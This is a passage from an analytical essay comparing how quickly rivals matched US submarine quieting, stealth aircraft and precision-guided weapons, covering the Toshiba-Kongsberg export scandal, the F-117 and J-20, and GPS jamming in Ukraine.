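Kumagai later exposed the sale. Japanese officials said he wrote to CoCom in December 1985, but according to other accounts he wrote to the trade ministry. When the ministry investigated in early 1986, Toshiba Machine's employees lied and destroyed documents, and the ministry closed the case. It reopened the case after The Washington Times published the story in March 1987. Pentagon officials said they had discovered the sale themselves by putting together clues.

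### Punishment in three countries

The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer in front of the press. The milder trade law that Congress passed in August 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred the two parent companies from US government contracts for the same period.

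In Japan, the chairman and the president of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned, although the parent company said it had known nothing about the sales. The government barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year and doubled its own staff of export inspectors to about 80. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The convictions covered only parts and software supplied later, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired.

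Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controllers over ten years. Much of this equipment had gone to military plants.

### Did the machines end the lead?

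| Date | Propeller machines | Soviet submarines |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | | First Victor III in service |
| 1981 | Contracts for the nine-axis machines | US Navy realises how quiet the Victor III is |
| 1983 | Nine-axis machines shipped; two installed by December | |
| Mid-1984 | | Akula and Sierra classes launched by now |
| Autumn 1984 | Nine-axis machines fully tested; five-axis machines working by the end of the year | |

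The naval analyst Norman Polmar concluded from these dates that the machines were "highly unlikely" to have quieted the Akula and Sierra, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*. The testing date comes from Kumagai, who had exposed the sale and so had little reason to play down its effects. An unnamed US official insisted in September 1987 that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. That is wrong for the Victor III, which Watkins had discussed in the Senate before the machines were ready. Watkins also said publicly in June 1985 that the Soviets were closing a gap that had been significant ten years earlier.

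The dates do not rule out a contribution from the machines. A shipyard can change a submarine's propeller after launch, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) notes that a new propeller is one of the few improvements a navy can make to an old boat. Watkins had testified in 1984 that sonars covering the lowest frequencies, including the beat of the propeller, worked against the Victor III every time. The Soviet navy therefore still had a propeller problem when the machines arrived. The machines could have helped solve it on later Akulas and on older submarines, and they would certainly have made good propellers faster and cheaper to produce.

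The Soviet Union may have had other machines that could do the work. Toshiba's employees said that on a visit to Leningrad they had seen a French machine cutting a "very twisted propeller". Toshiba had an interest in saying so, but the Norwegian police findings make the claim more believable.

### Walker's warning and Soviet research

John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold secrets to the Soviet Union from 1967 until 1985. His material let Soviet intelligence read messages about submarine operations, and Wrubel writes that it revealed how well the US Navy could track Soviet boats by their propeller noise. The U.S. Naval Institute suggests that Soviet designers had known of Western quieting methods for years but acted only when Walker's information convinced their superiors that Soviet submarines were very noisy.

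Soviet behaviour fits this explanation. In the late 1970s the Soviet navy began to concentrate on protecting its missile submarines near home, which puzzled American analysts until they learned in 1985 what Walker had sold. His spying also began early enough to influence the Victor III. Soviet shipyards could not have learned how to build quiet submarines just from a warning that theirs were noisy, but The National Interest's *Victor III* credits Walker with the quieting itself and presents espionage as a substitute for innovation.

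Soviet engineers had to learn how to quiet submarines largely for themselves. An account published by the Naval Submarine League describes a research department that recruited specialists in underwater sound, ship structures and water flow. No Soviet institution had trained people in ship quieting, so the department helped set up a naval faculty to teach it. American experts told The Christian Science Monitor in 1987 that Soviet engineers had made far more progress than Western intelligence had expected, including better machinery mountings and quieter coolant pumps. Soviet leaders probably paid for this work because of what Walker told them, and the Toshiba machines helped at most with the last stage.

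### From $1 billion to $100 billion

A secret assessment by US defence and naval intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, a Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor. The assessment also estimated that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to offset that gain. Other estimates ranged from "at least $1 billion", which the Pentagon gave in October 1987, to $100 billion.

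Estimates of the damage from the sales differ by a factor of 100, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the price of an entire new generation of American anti-submarine systems at about $30 billion. The U.S. Navy would have needed most of those systems anyway, because the Soviet Victor III and Akula submarines already existed, and by early 1985 the navy was designing the Seawolf submarine to counter them.

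Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale but from only 10 miles afterwards. By the formula above, the submarines' noise would have had to fall by 26 decibels, or more than 99.7 percent. New propellers could achieve that only if the old ones had made almost all of the noise that NATO listened for. Seven to ten years may be a fair estimate for propellers alone, but it does not measure how much the sale shortened the American lead in submarines.

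### What export controls can delay

Export controls work best on equipment that few firms can make and that needs regular support. Cutting off that support can reduce a machine's value even after delivery. Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times over 18 months to install the first four machines, and Norway ended software support when it discovered the sale.

Propeller machines were nevertheless hard to control, because one or two can supply a whole fleet. Export controls on goods that a buyer needs in bulk, such as AI chips, can still work despite some smuggling, but a single leak was enough to defeat the control on propeller machines. The Norwegian police named seven firms they suspected of breaking CoCom's rules. If each of seven suppliers had a 90 percent chance of obeying for ten years, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would obey would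 be only 48 percent.

Governments also disagreed about what to control. In 1976 an American company asked for permission to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses, and Washington agreed because similar French presses were available. CoCom refused because France had never admitted to selling any. Investigators found that French firms had exported the presses without asking CoCom, so the refusal cost the American company business without keeping presses from the Soviet Union. Wrubel adds that before the Toshiba case, Washington overlooked such evasions because it feared CoCom would collapse. CoCom was dissolved in 1994.

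Even perfect export controls would not have stopped Soviet engineers from mounting machinery on rafts to reduce noise, since they knew the principle and could develop the technique without imports. CoCom could delay Soviet purchases of precision tools, perhaps by several years, but it could not delay a Soviet decision to make submarines quieter.

### China and new ways to listen

China has taken even longer than the Soviet Union to build quiet nuclear submarines. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence rated China's fairly new Type 093 attack submarine as louder than the Soviet Victor III of 1978. By 2023 researchers at the US Naval War College expected China's next missile submarine, the Type 096, to be about as quiet as recent Russian ones, thanks to machinery rafts and quieter propulsion. But the Type 096 is not yet in service, and earlier American forecasts of quiet Soviet submarines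 were many years too early.

Quieting has also led navies to seek other ways to find submarines. Low-frequency active sonar detects echoes, so it can find a silent boat, but it gives away its own position. Underwater drones and cheap seabed sensors can listen from close by. Better magnetic sensors may help too, but the magnetic field of a steel hull weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive has only ten times the range. Researchers at the Australian National University predicted in 2020 that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s. No navy has publicly shown that it can reliably find quiet submarines across an open ocean.

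The intervals below compare the United States with the Soviet Union and count only nuclear submarines designed to be quiet.

| Interval | Quiet nuclear submarines |
|---|---|
| Test gap | About 18 years, from Tullibee in 1960 to the Victor III in 1978 |
| Service gap | About 17 years, from Thresher in 1961 to the Victor III in 1978; about 23 if the rival had to be as quiet as the Akula |
| Parity gap | At least 30 years, from 1961 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991; the Akula matched many American submarines, but most of the Soviet fleet was still louder |
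| Countermeasure gap | At least 30 years; from 1973 longer-range missiles let Soviet missile submarines stay behind the SOSUS barriers, but American submarines could still hunt them near their bases |

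## Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft evade radar much as quiet submarines evade sonar, by giving the enemy less to detect. The United States put the first one, the F-117, into service in October 1983. No rival had a stealth aircraft in service until China commissioned the J-20 in September 2017. The monopoly lasted about 34 years, even though a Soviet physicist had published an important part of the theory in 1962.

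### Radar echoes and the fourth root

A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. Engineers measure the strength of an aircraft's echo by its radar cross-section. An aircraft with a cross-section of one square metre returns as strong an echo as a metal ball whose outline covers one square metre. The cross-section changes with the viewing angle and the radar's frequency, and it can be far smaller than the aircraft itself.

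Shape reduces an aircraft's radar echo more than materials do, according to *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021). A flat metal panel reflects a radar pulse like a mirror, so tilting the panel sends most of the pulse away from the radar. A fin that meets a wing at a right angle sends the pulse straight back. An open engine inlet does too, because the waves bounce off the fan blades. Designers therefore tilt the fins, bend the inlet ducts and put the bombs inside the aircraft. Absorbing coatings weaken the remaining echo. Some contain particles that turn radio energy into heat. Others are a quarter of a wavelength thick, so that the reflection from the back of the layer cancels the one from the front.

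The radar pulse weakens with the square of the distance R on its way to the aircraft, and the echo weakens by the same factor on its way back. The power returning to the radar is therefore proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the aircraft's radar cross-section. A radar detects an aircraft when this power exceeds some minimum, so its maximum range is proportional to the fourth root of σ.

In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to cut the range of Soviet radars by a factor of ten. Detection range varies with the fourth root of an aircraft's radar cross-section, so this required a cross-section 10,000 times smaller. If a radar detects an ordinary bomber 400 kilometres away, the bomber, flying at 900 kilometres an hour, needs 27 minutes to reach it. A stealth bomber detected at 40 kilometres needs less than three. Each radar also covers only a hundredth of its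 former area, which opens gaps that a pilot can fly through.

Small reductions in an aircraft's radar cross-section achieve little. Halving the cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect the aircraft by only 16 percent, so adding a coating to an existing aircraft was rarely worthwhile. When engineers put radar-absorbing material on the U-2 spy plane, they spoiled its aerodynamics and lost an aircraft and its pilot in a test, as the Gillis recount in The Diplomat.

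### From a Soviet theory to the F-117

The Pentagon wanted such an aircraft because Soviet-made air defences had shot down many American-made attack aircraft in Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. To design one, engineers had to calculate a shape's radar echo before building it. The standard method treated each patch of a surface as part of an endless flat sheet, so it gave wrong answers near edges. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet defence ministry's main radar institute, published a correction for edges in 1962, and the US Air Force had it translated. Westwick writes that the American design teams, especially Northrop's, recognized his correction as a breakthrough.

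The Americans could use the theory quickly because they had studied radar echoes since the 1950s. The Air Force had paid for research at universities in Michigan and Ohio and for outdoor ranges where engineers measured the echoes of models. In the 1960s designers applied the results to the nose cones of ballistic missiles. Northrop and its competitor Lockheed also had their own computer programs for calculating echoes.

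Lockheed's radar experts proposed an aircraft made of flat panels, which colleagues nicknamed the "Hopeless Diamond". Kelly Johnson, who had founded the company's advanced design group, the Skunk Works, thought it would never fly. Gilli and Gilli note that he would have been right without fly-by-wire, in which a computer constantly adjusts the controls faster than a pilot could. Despite Johnson's doubts, Lockheed's managers put the radar experts in charge. Northrop, which gave its aerodynamics experts more say, lost the contract.

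Lockheed's prototype, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977, 20 months after the company received the contract. The F-117 followed in June 1981. The Pentagon revealed it in November 1988, when it had been in service for five years. (Gillis's article in The Diplomat dates its entry into service to 1987.) Northrop won the next contest with a curved flying wing, the B-2 bomber. Northrop was already designing curved stealth aircraft in the 1970s, although the usual explanation for the F-117's flat panels is that computers of that decade could not handle curves.

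F-117s first saw combat in Panama in December 1989. On 17 January 1991 they bombed Baghdad in the opening attack of the Gulf War, and Iraq did not shoot down any of them during the war. That record alone is weak evidence that stealth worked, because F-117s flew about 1,300 sorties and the coalition as a whole lost fewer than one aircraft per 1,000 combat sorties. Their targets are better evidence, because after Iraqi missiles brought down two ordinary F-16 fighters in a large daylight raid on Baghdad on 19 January, planners left the city centre mostly to F-117s and cruise missiles.

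### Why the Soviet Union did not build one

Soviet analysts learned of the American stealth programme from the trade press by 1975, within a year of the first studies. Sooner than many Americans, Soviet military theorists understood that stealth and precision weapons together could change how wars were fought.

Ufimtsev's theory could be used to predict the radar echo from a given shape, but not to make that shape fly. That required an organization willing to accept an aerodynamically bad aircraft, and powerful computers, an area in which the Soviet Union was behind. Ufimtsev later said that Soviet designers had shown no interest in his work. Johnson's reaction suggests that American designers might also have ignored it if DARPA had not paid two firms to compete.

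Manufacturing was another obstacle. The panels needed unusually tight tolerances, and the absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. Soviet shipyards welded whole submarine hulls from titanium, so Johnson chose a poor example when he claimed that the Soviet Union could not have copied his SR-71 spy plane, even from blueprints, because it could not cut, shape and weld the metal. But the quality control problems that made Soviet submarines noisy would have been just as harmful to a stealth aircraft.

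The Soviet Union probably also had less use for stealth aircraft. It planned to strike the United States mainly with missiles, and it had invested heavily in the radars and anti-aircraft missiles that stealth was meant to defeat. After 1991 Russia could not afford a large new programme. So for much of the monopoly, the United States had no rival both able and determined to end it.

### The followers

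| Aircraft | First flight | Entered service | Years after the F-117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 (United States) | December 1977 (Have Blue) | October 1983 | |
| J-20 (China) | January 2011 | September 2017 | 34 |
| Su-57 (Russia) | January 2010 | December 2020 | 37 |
| J-35 (China) | October 2012 (early prototype) | 2025 | About 42 |

The 34-year gap is between the F-117, a small bomber that could not fight other aircraft, and the J-20, a fighter. The J-20's closest American counterpart, the F-22, entered service in December 2005, so the gap between stealth fighters was only 12 years. The gap between large stealth bombers is still growing. *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (Asia Times, 2025) put the B-2's head start over China's planned H-20 at 27 years.

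China started its stealth fighter programme in the late 1990s, roughly 15 years after the F-117 entered service, and put the J-20 into service about 20 years later. Nearly half of the time between the two aircraft entering service therefore passed before China began serious work.

Russia's claim to have a stealth aircraft is weaker. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Here Comes Adversary Stealth* notes that the Su-57 prototype's engine fan blades were partly visible from the front and that its exhausts lacked the sawtooth edges of American designs. The Gillis suggest in The Diplomat that Russia may have meant the Su-57 to fight at close range, where stealth matters less.

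### Do Chinese aircraft match American ones?

Gilli and Gilli argued in 2019 that the J-20 was clearly inferior to the F-22. They cited features on its sides and rear that reflect radar, and its canards (small wings ahead of the main ones), which enlarge the radar echo from the front. Chinese media had reported problems with the flight-control software, which may explain why the designers chose a less stealthy shape that was easier to fly. Anonymous Chinese sources admitted that China had rushed the aircraft into service, and it still lacked the engines its designers wanted.

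Other observers see a serious stealth design. Aviation Week lists curved inlet ducts that hide the engine, internal weapons bays and sawtooth edges on the doors. Lockheed drew canards on early versions of what became the F-35, so canards do not prove that the designers were incompetent. Gilli and Gilli themselves warn in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (2018) that nobody can determine a radar cross-section from a photograph, although they make an exception for evident mistakes. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section once ranged from 0.000001 to 5 square metres. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, so the highest estimate implies a detection range 47 times as long as the lowest.

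China's new fighters have entered service progressively sooner after their American counterparts. Cliff (2021), in *China’s Development of Advanced Fighter Technology*, notes that China's J-10 became operational 27 years after the comparable American F-16, but the J-20 only 12 years after the F-22. The J-35 followed the F-35 by about 10 years. These figures compare only dates of entry into service, so they overstate China's progress if the newer aircraft fall further short of their American counterparts than the J-10 did of the F-16.

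Recent assessments remain sceptical of China's stealth aircraft. In June 2025, when American F-22s and F-35s outnumbered J-20s by about four to one, Asia Times rejected the idea that China or Russia was a peer in stealth aircraft. A year later Derek Ecklebe, a US Air Force officer at the service's China Aerospace Studies Institute, concluded, according to Military Times, that the J-35 copies features of the F-35 but puts less emphasis on adaptable software and new tactics. Most of these judgements come from Americans, and the J-20 has no known combat record. There is enough evidence to say that China ended the monopoly in 2017, but not to say how far its aircraft are behind.

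### A wreck, stolen files and an engineer

China had a lot of help developing stealth aircraft. After Serbian forces shot down an American F-117 in March 1999, Chinese and Russian specialists examined parts of the wreck. They obtained samples of the structure and coatings, but the design was more than twenty years old, and American designers had already abandoned the flat panels it used.

Chinese hackers got much newer material. According to Gilli and Gilli, they entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters.

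Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had helped design the B-2's exhaust system, sold his expertise to China. He travelled there between 2003 and 2005 and designed an exhaust nozzle to make a Chinese cruise missile harder for heat-seeking weapons to find. An American court convicted him in 2010 and sentenced him to 32 years in prison. His knowledge was valuable but narrow. The F-117's original design team had fifty engineers and the F-35 programme more than 6,000, so one defector from a modern programme can pass on only a small part of the knowledge behind it.

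Chinese engineers still had to learn how to hold tight tolerances in a factory, apply coatings that behaved differently from day to day, and write the flight software. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) concludes that stolen blueprints would hardly let a rival build an equally advanced weapon.

Gilli and Gilli add that the J-20 took about as long to develop as the F-22, roughly twenty years, so imitation saved China little time. But American industry had already built the F-117 when it began the F-22, while Chinese factories in the 1990s had worked mainly with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Because China started so far behind, imitation may have saved it a lot of time. When the US Air Force asked in 2017 what it would cost to resume making the F-22, six years after production stopped, the estimate was $10 billion before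 building any aircraft. Gilli and Gilli treat this as the price of copying one's own technology, but much of it would have paid for new tooling and for replacing obsolete parts.

### Why detecting an aircraft is not enough

The Serbian battery that shot down the F-117 on 27 March 1999 used Soviet missiles designed around 1960. Its commander, Zoltán Dani, had an old search radar with a wavelength of about two metres, which he later said picked up the aircraft only some 25 kilometres away. To keep NATO aircraft from finding and bombing the separate radar that guided the missiles, his crew switched it on for no more than about 20 seconds at a time. The battery also moved often, and Dani knew where to wait because the F-117s repeated their routes. His crew fired from about 13 kilometres away. NATO flew F-117s over Serbia for 78 days and lost only this one.

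Long radar waves are effective against stealth aircraft because they are about as long as a fin or a wingtip, which then no longer reflects them like a mirror. Coatings also become impractical because a quarter of a wavelength in air is 7.5 millimetres for a three-centimetre wave but half a metre for a two-metre one.

Long-wave radar locates aircraft imprecisely. The width of a radar beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a distance of 50 kilometres, a two-metre wave from a ten-metre antenna gives a beam 10 kilometres wide (0.2 radians), while a three-centimetre wave from a two-metre antenna gives a beam 750 metres wide. Operators can narrow both figures by comparing signals, but a missile usually has to explode within tens of metres of its target. A battery can use long-wave radar for warning and to learn where to look, but it generally needs short-wave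 radar to track the aircraft and guide the missile, and the aircraft's shape and coatings work best against short waves.

Stealth also makes jamming easier. An aircraft with a radar cross-section 10,000 times smaller needs a ten-thousandth of the jamming power to hide its echo at a given distance.

Defenders can combine several sensors to detect stealth aircraft. The aircraft's shape reflects much of a radar pulse away from the transmitter, but receivers placed far from the transmitter may detect the reflection. The network must then match faint signals from different places within seconds while the attacker tries to jam or bomb parts of it. Infrared sensors detect heat from the engines and skin without alerting the pilot, but clouds can block them, and a single infrared sensor does not directly measure distance.

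Ecklebe considers many of China's anti-stealth sensors unproven or limited by clutter and poor accuracy. He worries more about how China links its radars, passive detectors and satellites to shared command centres. This is a realistic concern, because a network can track a stealth aircraft long enough for a nearby battery to fire.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 seven B-2s bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and American officials reported no shots fired at them on the way in. Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defences, so the raid did not test the bombers against an intact network.

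A longer campaign, described in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), began on 28 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October. The only stealth aircraft among them is an F-35A that Iranian ground fire damaged over Iran in March. US officials at first reported only an emergency landing, but the inspector general later blamed "enemy fire", according to 林's *五角大廈證實美軍 F-35 匿蹤戰機在伊朗上空遭敵火受損* (2026). Neither description shows whether the weapon tracked the aircraft by radar or by engine heat.

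The Yeshiva World's *Incident That Alarmed The Pentagon* (2026) reports that an Iranian battery also fired a missile at an F-35 protecting oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Escorting slow ships through a narrow strait makes an aircraft's position easier to predict, much as the repeated routes did in 1999.

In *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*, Ceder (2026) reports that Air Force officials praised the F-35's performance in the region. They had an interest in doing so, but the losses broadly support them. Iran destroyed a non-stealthy F-15E and an A-10, and the United States lost at least 45 slow Reaper drones. A fair comparison would need to account for how many sorties each type flew and how well defended its targets were. Iran has shown that it can sometimes engage an F-35, but not that it can keep F-35s out of its airspace.

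The intervals below compare the United States with China and Russia and count any aircraft designed mainly around a low radar cross-section.

| Interval | Stealth aircraft |
|---|---|
| Test gap | About 33 years, from Have Blue in December 1977 to the J-20 in January 2011; about 32 if the Su-57's prototype counts |
| Service gap | About 34 years, from the F-117 in October 1983 to the J-20 in September 2017; about 12 for stealth fighters alone |
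| Parity gap | At least 43 years, from 1983 to the end of 2026; China has fewer stealth aircraft, and their quality is disputed |
| Countermeasure gap | About 37 years so far, from Panama in December 1989 to the end of 2026; no rival has yet shown that it can largely neutralize stealth aircraft |

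## Precision-guided weapons and the networks that direct them

A precision-guided weapon corrects its course after launch. American aircraft first dropped laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968, and the Soviet Union had similar bombs by about 1975. The networks of sensors, command posts and communications that find targets for such weapons spread much more slowly. Soviet officers described such a network in detail by the early 1980s, but the United States built one first. Russia did not use a working equivalent until its wars in Ukraine.

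### Four kinds of guidance

In laser guidance, someone points a laser at the target, usually from an aircraft. A sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflected light, and the fins steer the bomb toward it. The bomb can follow a moving vehicle, but cloud, smoke or dust can block the beam.

Satellite guidance works in any weather. A receiver in the weapon times radio signals from at least four satellites, calculates its own position and steers to coordinates that the crew entered before launch. The weapon will miss a truck that has driven away from those coordinates.

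Inertial guidance needs no outside signal. Sensors measure the weapon's accelerations and turns, and a computer adds them up to estimate its position. Errors add up too, so if the sensors misread acceleration by a constant amount a, the weapon is off course by ½at² after t seconds. An error of 0.001 metres per second squared produces a miss of 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. A bomb that falls for a minute can therefore rely on inertial guidance if its starting position is known exactly, but a long-range missile needs corrections in flight.

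With image guidance, a computer compares the view from a camera or radar with a stored picture, or a person watches the video and steers. Designers often combine methods. The American JDAM, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, uses satellite signals with inertial guidance as a backup.

### Accuracy instead of quantity

Armed forces measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius within which half of all shots land. If the misses follow a bell curve in every direction, the chance p that one shot lands within R metres of the aim point is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). The number of shots needed for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit is ln(0.1)/ln(1 − p), rounded up.

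*The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013) gives the accuracy of the shells below. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts 2007) gives an accuracy of 10 to 15 feet, or about 4 metres, for early laser-guided bombs. The figures for the unguided bomb and the size of its target are assumptions.

| Weapon | CEP | Must land within | Chance per shot | Shots for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
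| Unguided bomb | 60 m | 5 m | 0.5% | 479 |
| Laser-guided bomb | 4 m | 5 m | 66% | 3 |
| Unguided 155 mm shell fired 30 km | 260 m | 50 m | 2.5% | 90 |
| The same shell with a guidance kit | 30 m | 50 m | 85% | 2 |

The guidance kit screws into the nose of an ordinary shell and was expected to cost less than $3,000. Guided weapons need fewer shots, which also means fewer flights and less transport. After the 1991 Gulf War, a Pentagon advisory panel found that a ton of guided munitions typically replaced 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones and saved 35 to 40 tons of fuel.

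The calculation assumes that the gunners know the target's location. If their coordinates are off by 100 metres, the guided shell's chance of success drops from 85 percent to less than 2 percent. The unguided shell's chance barely changes, because it was likely to miss anyway. An army that buys guided weapons therefore gains little until it can also locate targets precisely.

### The munition and the network

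In *Succeeding in 21st Century Battle Network Competitions*, Stillion and Clark define a battle network as a combination of sensors, command, weapons and the communications that link them. Soviet writers called a fast, largely automated version a reconnaissance-strike complex. According to *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs*, they called one that used artillery and other short-range weapons a reconnaissance-fire complex.

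Many precision attacks do not need such a network. On the first night of the 1991 war, an F-117 hit Baghdad's main telephone exchange with one laser-guided bomb. The building was a fixed target that intelligence officers had identified beforehand. Watts compares this to how American bombers received their targets in the Second World War.

A moving target is much harder to hit. China designed its DF-21D ballistic missile to hit aircraft carriers. At a range of 1,000 nautical miles, the missile takes about ten minutes to arrive. A carrier travelling at 30 knots can cover five nautical miles in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres. Satellites or other sensors have to find the ship, track it and send corrections while the missile is in flight. Without them, China could have perfected the missile and still been unable to hit a ship.

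### A Soviet theory of an American system

In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote that new conventional weapons would be at least ten times as destructive as existing ones, with effects approaching those of weapons of mass destruction. Soviet theorists expected each guided weapon to have a 60 to 90 percent chance of destroying its target, whether fixed or mobile. They also expected attacks to reach ten times as deep behind the front as in the Second World War. These prospects alarmed them because the Soviet Union had spent heavily since the late 1960s on tanks and other conventional forces, which would become easy targets.

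The Soviets were partly describing American projects. In 1975 a Pentagon study argued that conventional weapons with "near zero miss" could replace nuclear ones in many situations. In 1978 DARPA began the Assault Breaker programme, which aimed to use an airborne radar to find Soviet armour far behind the front and missiles full of guided submunitions to attack it. By December 1982 tests in New Mexico had shown that this was feasible. The Soviets explained how the parts would work as one system and what that system would do to mass armies.

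The Soviet Union could not build the system, mainly because it lacked the electronics. In 1985 the CIA judged that Soviet computer technology had little prospect of catching up, and Watts puts the gap at up to a decade. The economy was also failing. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader that year, chose to reduce the competition with the United States, and in December 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would begin to leave Eastern Europe. The Soviet navy did have a limited version, in which satellites located ships for long-range missiles, but a warship on open water is easier to pick out than a tank in a forest.

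The theory had more influence in Washington. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that Andrew Marshall, head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted it into the American idea of a "revolution in military affairs". Marshall insisted that technology only makes such a revolution possible, and that the revolution happens when armed forces develop new ways of operating and, often, new organizations.

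### American use from 1972 to 2003

The Thanh Hoa bridge carried road and rail traffic toward South Vietnam. American crews attacked it repeatedly in the 1960s without bringing it down, and lost many aircraft. On 13 May 1972 they succeeded with laser-guided bombs. Between February 1972 and February 1973 the US Air Force used nearly 10,500 such bombs in Southeast Asia, and more than 5,100 were direct hits.

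The air force nevertheless took another 19 years to make guided bombs central to its plans. Watts attributes much of the delay to a culture in which fighter pilots valued their personal skill at dive-bombing. They also argued that Europe was often too cloudy for lasers, and the F-16's bombing computer seemed to offer good accuracy with cheap bombs. In 1991, however, pilots who stayed high enough to avoid Iraqi guns could not hit much with unguided bombs.

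| War | Guided share of American air munitions |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Less than 8% |
| Serbia and Kosovo, 1999 | About 30% |
| Iraq, 2003 | More than 60% |

The first and last figures come from Watts, while counts for 1999 vary by several percentage points. The increase is mostly due to a fall in the number of unguided munitions used, from over 210,000 in 1991 to under 10,000 in 2003. JDAM, which the United States first used in combat in 1999, also helped because it was cheap and worked through cloud. The United States still needed large stocks. In Afghanistan in 2001, its forces used about half of their roughly 10,000 JDAM kits in nine weeks, and the Pentagon had to expand production.

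The networks that direct precision weapons developed later than the weapons themselves. In 1991 American aircrews had almost no success against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, even when they saw a missile take off. Soviet observers thought the war had combined reconnaissance, communications and strikes in a single system for the first time. Watts is more cautious, because the system could not reliably find a fleeting target and hit it quickly. From late 2001, armed Predator drones made this possible in some places, because a crew could watch a person or vehicle for hours through a satellite link and then fire. Afghanistan and Iraq were good places to develop the technique because the enemy had few means of shooting down a slow drone.

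### When rivals followed

Rivals acquired individual guided weapons fairly quickly. The Soviet Union had copied the American Sidewinder air-to-air missile by the early 1960s and had laser-guided bombs in the 1970s. Rivals did not carry out long-range guided strikes until decades later. Some of the dates below are approximate, especially for the first guided bombs.

| Follower | First guided bombs or similar weapons | First long-range conventional precision strikes |
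|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | About 1975 | October 2015, cruise missiles fired from the Caspian Sea at Syria |
| China | Early 2000s | None in war; it displayed a land-attack cruise missile in 2009 |
| Iran | Mid-2000s | June 2017, guided ballistic missiles fired at Islamic State targets in eastern Syria |
| Armed groups | 2006, when a Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli warship | August 2019 or earlier; that month Houthi drones hit the Shaybah oil and gas facility in Saudi Arabia |

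In 2013 Watts still called long-range precision strike, meaning strikes that depend on a network, a "virtual monopoly" of the American military. In his view, this was because few other states needed to hit moving targets all over the world and because the network was very hard to build and run. Britain and France had the technical ability but would not pay. Watts had earlier emphasized the cost of keeping a global system of navigation satellites in orbit, which for years only the United States could afford.

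Access to satellite navigation is mostly no longer an obstacle to guiding munitions, because anyone can receive the basic American signals, and Russia, China and Europe now have navigation satellites of their own. A state still needs its own means of finding targets. China does not need to copy the whole American system, because it has concentrated on keeping American forces away from its region. *Weapons*, an essay on the spread of precision strike, estimated that the United States had had a battlefield edge for about twenty years and expected it to erode.

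Russia developed the short-range version first. In July 2014 Russian rocket artillery, apparently directed by drones, devastated a Ukrainian camp at Zelenopillya. In March 2024 a Russian drone found Ukrainian Patriot air-defence launchers on the move well behind the front, and a ballistic missile destroyed them soon afterwards. This was close to what Ogarkov's theorists had described forty years earlier, although Russia could do it only near its own territory. Since 2023 Russia has also fitted large numbers of old bombs with wings and satellite guidance.

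### Jamming in Ukraine

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the earth, so their signals are extremely weak when they reach a receiver. A jammer is a transmitter that drowns them out. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer as powerful as the satellite but only 20 kilometres from the receiver produces a signal a million times stronger there, ignoring the effects of antennas and signal processing.

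The American analyst Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided shell, hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Within six weeks, Russian jamming had reduced this to 6 percent. By the formula above, the number of shells needed for a 90 percent chance of a hit rose from 2 to 38. Excalibur cost about $223,000 a shell including development, according to Watts, so the cost of those shells rose from about $450,000 to $8.5 million. The Washington Post reported in the same year that Ukrainian assessments found JDAM bombs missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. Inertial guidance, which is meant to limit such errors, works badly if jamming has already corrupted the bomb's starting position.

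Designers have several ways to counter jamming. Some antennas ignore signals from the direction of a jammer, and some weapons home in on the jammer itself. Many Ukrainian drones can fly the last few hundred metres without a pilot if jamming cuts the radio link. Others navigate for up to 600 miles by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. Jamming has therefore made one type of guidance less effective, but only until users replace it. Replacement takes longer for an expensive shell than for a drone that a workshop can modify in days.

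### Cheap drones and the 2026 war with Iran

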